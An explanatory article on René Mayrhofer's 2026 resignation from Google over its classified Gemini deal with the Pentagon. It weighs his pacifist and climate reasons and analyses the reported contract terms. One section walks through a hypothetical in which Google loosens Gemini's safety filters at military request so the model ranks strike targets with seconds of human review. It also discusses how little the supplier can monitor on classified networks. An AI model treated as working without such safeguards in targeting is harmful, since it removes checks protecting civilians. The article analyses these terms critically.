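# René Mayrhofer's resignation from Google over its classified AI deal with the Pentagon

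## Who is René Mayrhofer, and how did he come to leave Google?

René Mayrhofer is an Austrian computer scientist and a professor of computer security at Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU). From 2017 to 2019 he led the team that protects Android, Google's operating system for phones, and he then advised the team from Austria. In May 2026 he resigned because Google had agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its artificial intelligence (AI) models for classified work. Business Insider's *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) broke the news in June and quoted from his farewell note to colleagues, in which Mayrhofer, a pacifist, wrote that Google's management had lost its moral compass. Other employees later left over the company's military work. In October, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported the resignation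 of one of them, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind.

The models belong to Gemini, a family of AI systems that Google offers to the public as a chatbot and sells access to for companies and governments. The deal brings them onto classified networks, which a government keeps separate from the public internet and reserves for secret material. Only people with a security clearance can use these networks. Classified work can include planning military operations and gathering intelligence, according to Business Insider.

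Google's customer is the US Department of Defense, which runs the armed forces and is often called the Pentagon, after its headquarters near Washington. The Trump administration calls it the Department of War, which until 1947 was the name of the department that ran the US Army. Official announcements in 2026 use that name or its abbreviation, DoW. Mayrhofer called it the "US Ministry of War".

### From Linz to Android

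Mayrhofer took his doctorate in Linz and spent most of his early career at universities. His speaker's profile at Forum Alpbach, an Austrian conference, lists him as a researcher in Linz from 2002 to 2005, a research fellow at Lancaster University in England until 2008, and then a professor at the University of Vienna. After a year as head of research and development at an Austrian company, he became a professor at the University of Applied Sciences in Hagenberg, near Linz, in 2010. There he ran a research centre for secure, easy-to-use mobile devices. One result, according to Google Research's *Rene Mayrhofer*, was a prototype of an Austrian driving licence that people could carry on an Android phone.

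Mayrhofer had studied Android's security from outside Google since 2009. The source code was public, but the engineers were hard to reach. In *Why I'm Forced to Say Farewell*, the version of his farewell note on his own website, Mayrhofer (2026) recalled how frustrating it was for outside researchers to discuss new protections with those engineers. In 2017, when Android had just passed two billion users, Google offered him the job of Director of Android Platform Security, and he moved to the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

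Platform security concerns the operating system more than any single app. The team has to protect the data on a stolen phone, stop a malicious app from reading another app's data, and get fixes to devices from many manufacturers. Mayrhofer said the team's motto was to make things so secure that its own members could not break them, whether the phone cost $1,000 or $100.

He named several achievements from those years, and two of them show what the motto meant in practice. The first was encryption on cheap phones. Encryption scrambles the data on a device so that a thief who gets at the memory can't read it without the key. Because this takes computing power, the weakest Android phones went without it for years. Android 10, released in 2019, made encryption the default even on the cheapest devices.

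The second achievement, called insider attack resistance, protected users against Google itself. A good part of Mayrhofer's work at the company went into sparing users the need to trust it. On many phones, a tamper-resistant chip checks the owner's PIN or pattern and guards the encryption keys. Anyone able to replace the chip's software could in principle get the keys out. The phone's manufacturer and Google are the obvious candidates, since they issue the updates. In 2018, with Android Pie, Google's engineers began to close this route. According to a summary of a talk by Mayrhofer on the Google Research page, neither Google nor the manufacturer can now use altered chip software to extract the keys without the user's cooperation. In the talk, "insider" meant anyone with privileged access while a phone is being made or updated, whether they act maliciously or make an honest mistake.

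With three colleagues, he also published *The Android Platform Security Model*, which describes the threats that Android's designers assume and the rules they use to counter them. No formal account of this kind had been public before the first version in 2019. One co-author was Nick Kralevich, whom Mayrhofer thanks in his farewell note for trusting him with the job.

### His title in 2026

News reports differ on the position he gave up. Business Insider and TechRadar's *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* called him a director for Android platform security, while the headline of Telecomlive's *Google’s Android security head resigns* called him the current head of the team.

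Older biographies, however, indicate that Mayrhofer stopped heading the team in 2019. *René Mayrhofer, Google*, a profile written that year for USENIX, an association that runs computer security conferences, describes him as head of the team, on leave from Linz but still supervising students there. According to his own entry on JKU's *LIT Secure and Correct Systems Lab*, he was director at Google's headquarters from 2017 to 2019 and has advised on Android security since. An undated Google Research profile, which lists a 2023 publication, also describes him as a former head of the team who combines a university post with an advisory role.

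Some reports give Mayrhofer a third title. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026) says he moved from director to a principal engineering and architecture role, as does the body of Telecomlive's article, and TechSpot calls him a principal software engineer. This need not conflict with the biographies, because principal engineer is a grade for senior technical staff, whether or not they manage anyone, while "adviser" describes what he did. He probably held the grade and worked as a part-time adviser, although Google has not publicly confirmed the grade.

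Some reporters called Mayrhofer a director, the only description of his role that does not fit 2026. The university and Google, which knew his position best, both put his time as head of the team in the past, and he did not claim otherwise. The reporters may have taken the title from his public note, which opens with the director's job that Google offered him in 2017. In a social media post, preserved on a page of messages tagged *#dow*, he described his recent work as a part-time engagement in the Android security and privacy team since his return to Austria.

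When he resigned, Mayrhofer was a part-time specialist and no longer a head of department. He had run an important team for about two years and stayed close to it for several more. He did not work in the cloud business, which made the deal and sells computing and AI services to other organisations, and by his own account he had little to do with it. His resignation is therefore poor evidence of dissent among the executives responsible for military contracts. It carries more weight as the judgment of an expert who had known the company from the inside for almost nine years and who specialised in protecting people from the misuse of technology.

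Mayrhofer told Business Insider that as a tenured academic in the EU he did not depend on Google's pay, and that he did not blame team members who stayed. He said the decision was hard because of the good he could still do for Android's security.

### From the deal to the resignation

The deal became public in late April 2026. Fortune (2026) credits the first report to The Information, a technology news site, and Google said that month that it had signed. The agreement allows the Pentagon to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", a phrase Mayrhofer later objected to. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements on AI for classified networks with eight companies, including Google. Some employees had urged Google's leaders not to sign. By 4 May, when Fortune wrote about the protests,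 management had told staff in a memo that it was proud to work with the military and would continue to do so.

Mayrhofer dated his farewell note 18 May, about three weeks after the first reports. He told colleagues that resigning had become "unavoidable". He would serve out his notice, which ran until August, but immediately stop any work on AI systems that might fall under the deal.

The note stayed inside Google for almost three weeks before Mayrhofer put it on his website. The page was last updated on 7 June, and *Only choice to resign* (2026), a reposted news report, gives the same date for its publication. He had edited the text lightly. For example, the May version called strictly defensive military action "somewhat more nuanced" than offensive war, while the public version called it "somewhat different". The charges against management are the same in both.

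Few people noticed the post until around 11 June, when Business Insider reported that it had obtained the internal note. Mayrhofer confirmed that the note was authentic and added some comments, but Google did not respond to a request for comment. Other technology sites had covered the story by 12 June. Telecomlive quotes a remark from his website that the note had spread "far wider than he expected".

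Many readers therefore learned of the resignation in June, more than three weeks after he had announced it to colleagues. He was still working for Google at the time. eWeek reported that his employment would end on 31 August and that he would spend the remaining weeks handing over his projects. That date fits a three-month notice period starting at the end of May.

### After Google

No public report confirms that he left on 31 August or suggests that he changed his mind. His social media announcement, posted by the end of July, reads as final. He wrote that he would no longer be able to put people in touch with teams inside Google. This is a practical loss for outside researchers, because he had been offering the kind of access he had lacked himself before 2017.

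In the post on *#dow*, Mayrhofer said Android remained one of his research interests, in particular the Android Open Source Project, the part of the system whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. He invited other researchers to work with him on it. His other topics included private digital identity, end-to-end encryption, network privacy and ways of checking where software comes from, all of which he meant to pursue "from a purely academic point of view".

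Most of this work was under way before he resigned. JKU's research portal lists him as head of a laboratory for private digital authentication, which opened in 2020 and has funding until the end of 2026. The aim is to let people prove their identity in everyday physical settings without giving up their privacy. He also co-leads a project on the social side of digital identity that runs until January 2028. In April 2026, a few weeks before he wrote the note, he gave a talk on what makers of other devices could learn from Android's security.

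The Austrian press had covered Mayrhofer before. JKU's list of coverage includes a February 2026 article about a ban on social media, with a remark in its headline that there are many ways to do it badly, and an Austrian internet conference on digital democracy in January. Even so, Austrian and German media appear to have given his resignation little or no coverage, and the known reports come from English-language business and technology outlets. He seems to have said little in public about leaving beyond the two versions of the note, his comments to Business Insider and the social media post.

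## What reasons did he give, and do they hold together?

Mayrhofer's main reason for leaving was pacifism. In the farewell note he wrote that he had "long ago decided" not to work for militaries that engage in offensive warfare, and Google's deal with the Pentagon brought that decision into conflict with his job. He also complained that management had given up a climate goal and no longer discussed such decisions with staff, and he feared that the Pentagon would turn Google's AI on Europeans like himself. The pacifist argument carries most of the weight. In outline, it has four premises and a conclusion:

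1. Mayrhofer will not work for a military that wages offensive war.
2. The US military now wages offensive war.
3. Google supplies the US military with AI.
4. By working for Google, Mayrhofer would support that military "transitively", and his principle forbids this too.
5. Therefore he must leave Google.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Google has confirmed that it supplies the military, which nobody disputes. The refusal to work for an aggressor is a personal commitment that others may not share. That leaves the claims about the US military and indirect support to examine.

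Mayrhofer based his view of the US military on international law. He wrote that the current US government had repeatedly violated it under the heading of "any lawful purpose". Legal evidence would have to settle whether that is true, but even if it is, it does not prove that the US military wages offensive war. A country can defend itself by unlawful means, for example by bombing hospitals in the country that invaded it. The UN Security Council can also authorise an attack on a state that has not attacked anyone else. Besides breaches of the law, Mayrhofer has to show that the United States has started wars.

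Mayrhofer had held his principle for years, so the timing of his resignation also needs an explanation. He joined Google in 2017, when Donald Trump was already president, and he admits that he and his family had "qualms". A year later he signed the open letter against Google's work for the Pentagon, and the company gave that work up. In February 2025, as Business Insider notes, Google removed the pledge against weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles, and Mayrhofer stayed for another fifteen months. This is consistent with his argument as it stands, because he objected to Google supplying the military, and removing the pledge only allowed the company to do that, while signing the contract committed it to doing so.

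He called the choice both hard and easy. It was hard because he had to give up his work for Android's users and leave a team he thought highly of. It was easy because he had decided on his rule long before Google signed the deal, and because he did not need the salary.

These descriptions are not quite consistent. If he was following a strict rule, he had nothing to weigh, yet he told Business Insider that he had been balancing the good he could still do against "tolerating the military angle". He may have meant only that he regretted giving up the chance to do that good. But if he did weigh the two, his rule has exceptions, and doing enough good for phone users could in principle have justified staying.

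### Can work on phone security support a war?

The claim about indirect support is the weakest step in his argument. Mayrhofer worked on phone security and knew of no part he had played in the deal. His rule against working for a military applies to his case only because of the word "transitively".

In mathematics, a relation is transitive if it passes along a chain. If Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Clara, then Anna is taller than Clara. Friendship is not transitive, since Anna may never have met Ben's other friends. Mayrhofer's field gave him a reason to think in terms of chains, because his team's work against insider attacks started from the fact that a phone's owner depends on everyone who prepares its updates. But moral support does not necessarily pass along a chain of employment as easily as technical trust passes along a chain of software.

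One reason to think that work on Android supports the Pentagon's use of AI is that Android helps Google earn the profits that it spends on AI. Roytburg (2024), in *Google unceremoniously dropped its promise of carbon neutrality*, reported that the company planned to invest nearly $100 billion in AI over the following years. Google does not keep its phone earnings separate from the money it spends on Gemini, so an engineer who makes phones more attractive to buyers helps to pay for the models that the Pentagon uses.

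Employing a professor known for protecting users from surveillance also improves Google's reputation, and a good reputation makes it easier to hire people, including for military work. By Mayrhofer's account, many computer scientists wanted to work at Google, and colleagues met his job offer with congratulations or envy. He connects this with the company's principles and its openness.

Employees who could object but choose to say nothing may also share the blame for what happens. Fortune's *Inside Google's Civil War* described this view during an earlier round of protests. Meredith Whittaker, who then led Google's Open Research group and had helped to organise a staff walkout, said people were beginning to say "I don't want to be complicit in this". She saw few other checks on the power of technology companies. The argument was strong in 2018, when protest had just worked, but it is weaker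 in 2026, when current and former employees told Fortune that they had lost most of their leverage. An employee without influence is less to blame for staying, although leaving may be the only way left to object.

All these arguments would condemn nearly everyone, so they give no particular reason to leave one employer. If any contribution to Google's income supports a war, so does buying a Pixel phone or clicking on a search ad. By the same reasoning, the firm that cooks for Google's canteens supports the war, and so does a teacher whose pension fund owns Google shares. Taxes support war more directly, because they pay for soldiers and bombs without a company in between, and Mayrhofer himself would have paid US income tax during his years in California.

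His conduct suggests that he does not hold the principle that strictly. He agreed to work out his notice and immediately gave up only the AI work that might fall under the deal. If every hour of work for Google supported an offensive war, then spending three months handing over security projects would support it too. He also wants to keep studying the open-source part of Android. Google leads that project and builds its own phone software on it, so the company will still benefit from whatever he finds, though it will no longer be paying him.

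A defender of Mayrhofer can reply that support comes in degrees, and that a job differs from the other cases in several ways:

- **Choice:** The state compels people to pay taxes, and a person who refuses may go to prison. A tenured professor can give up a part-time job without hardship.
- **Direction:** A customer buys a product and goes home. An employee puts skill and time at the company's disposal and works towards goals that its managers set.
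- **Identification:** Google told its staff to bring their own values to work, as Mayrhofer recalls. People who accept that invitation have reason to care whether the company still shares those values.

These replies explain why a job can matter more than a phone purchase, but they do not show that he had to resign. Catholic moral theology has long distinguished two kinds of cooperation in wrongdoing. It always forbids formal cooperation, which means sharing the wrongdoer's aim. It can accept material cooperation, which means helping without sharing that aim, if the help is remote and the helper has a good enough reason. By this standard Mayrhofer could have stayed, because his work on phone security was remote from the deal and protecting the phones of billions of people is a good reason.

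By this standard, the argument is stronger for some of his colleagues. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, worked much closer to the AI models, so the link between his work and the Pentagon's use of it was more direct. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he judged the restrictions in Google's contract even weaker than those OpenAI had obtained, and wrote that he could not stay "in good conscience".

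Mayrhofer's argument is therefore best read modestly, as showing that he had good reason to leave but that others in his position could reasonably have stayed. He seems to have seen it much the same way, since he described the conflict in personal terms. He told Business Insider that he "can't/won't personally align" with the company's direction, and in a social media post on Elektrine he called the deal "completely misaligned with my personal ethical principles". He did not blame the team members who stayed, explaining that they depended on a salary. But this treats staying as something that needs an excuse, so he may have thought that colleagues as financially secure as he was ought to leave too.

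### George the chemist

The British philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar dilemma in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George, who has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, cannot find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man answers that the research will go ahead anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples who will probably push the work along faster.

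A utilitarian judges actions by their consequences for everyone's well-being, and would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would probably take longer to develop. Williams thought this was wrong. He argued that people build their lives around certain commitments, and that requiring them to set these aside whenever doing so would have better consequences attacks their integrity. He also held that each person is more responsible for what he does himself than for what others will do if he refuses.

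Williams's view helps Mayrhofer answer the objection that one phone security expert's resignation was unlikely to deprive the military of an AI model. The Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, and Fortune notes that Google can defend itself by pointing to the others. On this view, Mayrhofer could accept all of this and still refuse to take part, because his reason for leaving did not depend on changing what the Pentagon would do.

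But the most important difference between the cases is that George would be doing weapons research himself, while Mayrhofer's daily work was harmless in itself and did a great deal of good. George's job clearly conflicts with his commitment, so Williams can go straight to asking whether integrity outweighs the consequences. An appeal to integrity explains why Mayrhofer should not do what he believes to be wrong, but it doesn't establish whether protecting phones at Google was wrong. That depends on the problem of indirect support.

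The consequences also differ. George's refusal would let a keener chemist take his place and bring the weapons sooner, whereas Mayrhofer's successor will work on phones, and the military will get neither more nor less from Google. Mayrhofer's departure does hurt Android users and the outside researchers he used to help, and a critic could say that he avoided complicity himself but left them worse off. The harm is hard to measure but probably small, since he worked part-time in a large team and plans to continue much of his research at the university.

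George also has far more to lose, because he needs the money for his family, whereas Mayrhofer had a permanent post to return to. Resigning was therefore less of a sacrifice for Mayrhofer than refusing would be for George. That doesn't make Mayrhofer's reasons any worse, and having the post removed the best excuse he could have had for staying.

### Offensive and defensive war

A strict pacifist rejects all war, including self-defence. Mayrhofer calls himself a pacifist but rules out only work for militaries engaged in "offensive warfare". His description of his position on defensive action changed slightly between the two versions of the note, from "somewhat more nuanced" to "somewhat different". The first wording suggests that he would judge defensive action case by case and might still refuse to support it, while the second treats defence as a separate category to which his rule may not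 apply at all. It is unclear from either phrase whether he would work for an army that only defends its own territory, or for one that helps an ally under attack. He could resign without settling this because he believed that the US military was fighting offensive wars, but he would need to settle it before a company could use his principle to decide which military contracts it may sign.

Defensive and offensive wars are hard to tell apart in practice. Governments that start wars usually describe them as defence, often against an attack they say is coming. A war can also turn from defensive to offensive, for example if a country drives out an invader and then marches on the invader's capital. A person who refuses to support offensive war has to judge each conflict individually and reassess it as it continues.

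An AI model is in a worse position to make that judgment. Gemini is a general-purpose model that can translate a message, summarise a hundred reports or write software, and an army needs all of these done whichever kind of war it is fighting. A plan for moving fuel to an airbase looks much the same whether the aircraft are going to stop an invasion or begin one. Even the weapons involved don't show which kind of war it is, because an attacker uses air defences to shield its advancing troops and a defender may bomb airfields deep inside the aggressor's country.

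Whether a task is offensive or defensive depends on the war as a whole, but a model receives one request at a time. Engineers can train a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions for making nerve gas, because the request itself shows the danger. They have no comparable way to make it refuse fuel plans only when they serve an unjust war. That would require information about which conflict the plan was for and who had started it, and the model would depend on its military user for that information.

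This leaves the contract and the choice of customer as places to draw the line. The phrase "any lawful purpose" does not distinguish between offensive and defensive operations, and neither does Google's public position. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the company still opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight". Neither objection rules out a war of aggression aimed entirely at people abroad in which officers approve every strike.

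On this point Mayrhofer's argument is stronger than it looks. If neither the model nor the contract can keep Google's AI out of offensive operations, anyone who objects to such operations has to object to having the Pentagon as a customer, as he did. But a company that refuses the US military for this reason also withholds its tools from defensive work, such as protecting an ally's cities from missiles, and he does not discuss this drawback. A strict pacifist can accept it, but someone who finds defence "more nuanced" has to explain why preventing offensive uses justifies giving up defensive ones.

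### Did Google quietly abandon carbon neutrality?

Mayrhofer also objected to Google's conduct on climate. He wrote that its management had "quietly abandoned its goals to become carbon-neutral". He attributed this to the energy that AI models consume, then introduced the military deal with the word "Worse". The climate complaint supports his broader charge that management has lost its moral compass, but his pacifist reasons for leaving don't depend on it.

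The core of it is true. Google had claimed since 2007 that its operations were carbon neutral. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Is No Longer Claiming to Be Carbon Neutral* (2024), the claim rested on carbon offsets, payments for projects elsewhere that are supposed to prevent or absorb emissions. Google bought enough of them to match the emissions from its buildings, data centres and business travel. Google's *2024 Environmental Report* (2024) then announced that, starting in 2023, "we're no longer maintaining operational carbon neutrality", and called this an "evolution of our strategy".

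Mayrhofer gets some details wrong, or at least states them loosely. He remembers carbon neutrality as a goal Google still hoped to reach when he joined in 2017. By its own account, the company had already been carbon neutral for ten years, though only in its operations and with the help of offsets. He may have been thinking of the supply chain, which Google's claim didn't cover.

The word "quietly" is only partly accurate. Google announced the change on page 40 of a long report, in a passage about carbon credits, but the report was public, and Bloomberg and Fortune covered the change in July 2024. Mayrhofer's website links to Roytburg's Fortune article, published almost two years before he resigned.

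His explanation is also incomplete. Roytburg connected the decision with AI, and Google's emissions had risen by nearly 50% since 2019. Under the old method, however, Google could have remained neutral by buying more offsets, but it chose to stop buying them. Critics had long doubted whether cheap offsets achieve much, and Google said it would focus on removing carbon from the air instead. AI made neutrality more expensive to claim, but Google also had a respectable reason to drop the claim, because it was weaker than it sounded.

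Google replaced the claim with a harder target: it now aims to reach net-zero emissions by 2030, which means first cutting its emissions and then removing as much carbon as it still emits. ESG Dive reports that the target requires Google to halve its emissions, including those from its supply chain, from their 2019 level. Google also wants to run on carbon-free energy at every hour of the day by 2030.

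Google is moving away from that target. Its emissions rose by 18% in 2025 and were 81% above the 2019 level, according to ESG Dive. *Google’s Carbon Emissions Fall* reports a total of about 14.5 million tonnes. Half of the 2019 level would be roughly 4 million tonnes, so Google would have to cut its emissions by more than 70% in five years. It has also begun to buy carbon removal for the remainder. Its contracts grew from about 62,500 tonnes at the end of 2023 to 1.38 million by the 2026 report, which is about a third of what it would need for a single year even if it halved its emissions from the 2019 level.

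Most of the growth comes from building data centres. Brandt (2026), Google's chief sustainability officer, writes in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that supply-chain emissions grew by 25% in 2025, partly because of new AI infrastructure. Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* lists computing hardware, steel and concrete among the main sources. Emissions from Google's own operations fell by 2%, although its electricity demand rose by 37%.

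That fall depends on how Google counts its emissions. The company buys clean energy under long-term contracts and deducts it when calculating the emissions from its electricity use. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* puts Google's 2025 emissions from electricity and other purchased energy at 2.8 million tonnes after that deduction, and at 15.1 million tonnes based on the average emissions of the grids its sites draw on. Both methods are standard, and the clean power Google pays for is real, but the larger number gives a better idea of how much energy its data centres take from grids that still burn coal and gas.

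Ernst & Young's review also covers supply-chain emissions that Google leaves out of its target, such as those from some purchases that Google says it has little influence over. Including these, the total for 2025 was about 18.8 million tonnes.

Google has not formally given up the 2030 target, but Brandt calls it a "moonshot" that was "intentionally aspirational" from the start and says that reaching it is "getting harder". She published this on 30 June 2026, six weeks after Mayrhofer wrote his note, so he could not have known the new figures. They support his complaint better than the example he chose, which was Google dropping its claim to be carbon neutral. That claim relied largely on cheap offsets, and Google had some reason to drop it. The 2030 target called for real cuts, but the company's emissions have risen by four fifths, largely because of AI.

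### What he did not allege

Mayrhofer gave no warning about the security of Android, the product he worked on. He reported no leak of users' data and no weakness in the system, which he still calls the most exciting operating system of its kind. His remark that the team had protected users even from "a potentially malicious sub-part of Google itself" describes a precaution and does not mean that he had found such a group.

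Mayrhofer's note states a limit on his own conduct: "Proactively harming people is not something that I can or will be involved with." It does not say that Google wanted to hurt anyone. TechSpot's *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense partnerships* combined part of the quoted sentence with its own words, making him appear to condemn Google's "willingness" to harm people.

He also did not claim to know of a case in which the Pentagon had misused Gemini. He would probably not have known of one, since he did not work on the deal and the military's use of the models is secret. When he wrote that Google's products would "likely be used directly against me and mine", he was making a prediction based on his view of the current US government and on what he understood the contract to permit.

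## What does Google's deal allow the Pentagon to do?

Google's deal allows the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for anything the US government may lawfully do. The contract also has wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons that lack human control, but no known term lets Google enforce it. Neither side has published the text. The main terms come from The Information, which relied on one person familiar with the matter, and Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relayed them on 28 April:

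- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home, or for autonomous weapons and the selection of their targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control".
- Google gets no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

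The permission to use Google's AI for any lawful purpose is the best-supported of the reported terms. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a separate source for it, and GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes* summarises a news report based on several people familiar with the deal. The terms on vetoes and filters come only from The Information's source. Google has confirmed that it signed the deal but has never confirmed specific terms, as The Next Web noted in *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

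Google has publicly described the deal as ordinary business. A spokesperson told Reuters that selling access to its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms" was a responsible way to support national security. According to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of technology firms doing such work. Google also says it opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight. This position closely matches the reported clause, so The Information probably reported that clause accurately.

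### How strong is "should not be used for"?

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, an AI law research institute, thinks this wording has no legal force. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, he reads the phrase as meaning that such uses would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract. Drafters who want a ban usually write "shall not" or "may not". Without a breach, Google has no grounds to sue, and it probably has no special right to cut off the service either.

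Bullock was judging only a few published phrases. The rest of the contract could define "domestic mass surveillance", or let Google withdraw if the Pentagon ignored the agreed intention. Either term would make the clause stronger than he thought. Even if the clause only states an intention, Google could cite it outside court, in a complaint to officials or to Congress.

The standard for autonomous weapons is also vague. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, said that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to intervene between identifying a target and ordering fire. The phrase resembles the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quoted that rule in a letter to Pete Hegseth, the defense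 secretary, and asked how the department decides which level is appropriate. She added that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The contract may therefore require little more of the Pentagon than its existing policy does, and the Pentagon can change that policy.

The word order also makes it unclear what the condition about human oversight applies to. The reported text lists domestic mass surveillance, then autonomous weapons, then the condition, which may apply only to the weapons. If it applies to surveillance too, the Pentagon could monitor Americans on a large scale as long as somebody supervised the system. Google's public statement has the same order and the same ambiguity. On either reading, the restriction on surveillance is only domestic, so it doesn't protect people in other countries.

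### One request, from start to finish

To see how the terms work together, suppose a military unit is planning air strikes abroad. Its software sends Gemini intelligence reports on 200 buildings, with an instruction to rank the buildings by their importance to the enemy's army.

The unit first needs a lawful purpose. Choosing military targets in a war can be lawful, and the government's lawyers decide whether it is lawful here, without Google's involvement.

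Gemini might still refuse some requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). If Gemini's filters block a similar request, the Pentagon can ask Google to loosen them, and Google has to help. It is unclear from the published extracts whether Google may refuse a particular change.

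The wording on autonomous weapons applies here because it covers target selection. The unit replies that an officer will check the ranking before any aircraft takes off. If the officer has ten minutes, each building gets three seconds. The known text sets no minimum review time, and on Toh's reading the Pentagon could call this appropriate oversight.

If Google somehow learned of the three seconds and objected, it couldn't veto the ranking, because the ranking is part of an operational decision. If Bullock is right, Google couldn't claim a breach of contract either. It could complain to the Pentagon or decline to renew the contract when it expires.

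In this case, Google's duty to adjust its filters matters most. A filter applies to every request, even when no one at Google is watching, and it was the only Google safeguard that could have stopped the ranking. Once Google has loosened it, the remaining restraints are the officer, the military's lawyers and any limits Gemini keeps from its training.

There is a reasonable argument for the no-veto term, but it supports leaving decisions to the state only if someone other than the supplier can check them, and few people can do that on classified networks. The argument is that governments, unlike software suppliers, answer to voters and courts for the wars they fight. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that officials call it unworkable for the military to argue with a supplier over individual uses. Some critics of military AI also dislike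 the idea of a corporate veto. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told The Intercept that it was worrying to see companies make wartime decisions that are "ultimately state obligations".

The limits on requests about Americans are just as weak. Warren writes that the department regularly acquires huge commercial datasets with personal information on US citizens. If an analyst asked Gemini to trace the movements of everyone in such a dataset, the contract would discourage this only if it counted as "domestic mass surveillance". The term has no public definition, and the Pentagon could say it had merely analysed data it bought legally.

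### What can Google see on a classified network?

The Pentagon reaches Gemini through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Military software can use the API to send thousands of requests and feed the answers into other systems, as in the example of the 200 buildings, without a person typing each question as they would with a chatbot. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that one US official complained of being unable to build AI agents on the Pentagon's unclassified AI service because it offered no API access.

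The deal covers Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks. Level 6 is for secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). Google cannot see the requests, the answers or the decisions that follow on these networks, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Google employees had made the same point in a letter opposing the deal.

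The network's isolation may not be the whole explanation. Google told Reuters that the access could run on Google's own infrastructure, and a supplier's staff can work inside a classified system if they have security clearances. OpenAI says it will involve its own staff in its classified deployment and run its own checks on how the Pentagon uses its models. So if The Next Web is right that Google can't see how the Pentagon uses its models, that is at least partly a result of what Google negotiated. Google may still learn something indirectly, since a request to loosen a filter reveals roughly what the filter was blocking.

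Another supplier's experience suggests that such glimpses tell a company little. Anthropic, whose Claude model was on the military's classified systems before Gemini, had stricter terms than Google. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in a US strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

### What did Google already do for the Pentagon?

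Google signed the classified deal on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), and described it as an amendment to its existing contract with the Pentagon. Google had been selling cloud computing to the department since December 2022, when it won a share of a $9 billion contract, The Next Web reports.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies were to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". More than 400 pages of these contracts and their amendments became public in September 2026, after a lawsuit described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

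These papers suggest that Google's description of the deal as "API access" is incomplete. The classified deal may well consist of access to standard commercial models, as Google says, but the company had already promised the Pentagon considerable expert help. It had agreed to advise the Pentagon's AI office on strategy, brief officials on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" and hold seminars on responsible AI. In return, the department could tell the companies about military missions so that they could adapt their technology to them. All four contracts included plans to refine AI models repeatedly for fields such as intelligence analysis and "autonomous systems".

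Google's most visible military product is GenAI.mil, a service for sensitive but unclassified work. Hegseth announced it on 9 December 2025. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) lists writing documents and doing research among its uses. The Pentagon planned the service for more than three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors, and says 1.3 million people used it within five months. Gemini was the only model at first. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

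It is not entirely clear which contract Google amended in April. The Intercept treats the classified deals as follow-ups to the July 2025 contracts, while a Google spokesperson quoted by The Decoder called the deal an extension of a November agreement. Both can be true if the November agreement revised the July contract.

### Did OpenAI and xAI get better terms?

OpenAI signed its classified deal on 27 February 2026, two months before Google, and appears to have kept more control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause that lets the Pentagon use its system "for all lawful purposes", so the basic permission is the same. But OpenAI says it runs the "safety stack" (the software that screens requests and answers) itself and won't supply models with the "guardrails off". It also provides its models only through the cloud, so the Pentagon can't install them on a drone,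 for example, where they might work without a connection to a human operator.

OpenAI names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. *Perfectly Transparent*, by the blogger drew337494, quotes OpenAI's assurance that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limits. If the contract does this, it provides a protection that Google's reported terms lack, since "any lawful purpose" would cover more uses whenever the law became more permissive.

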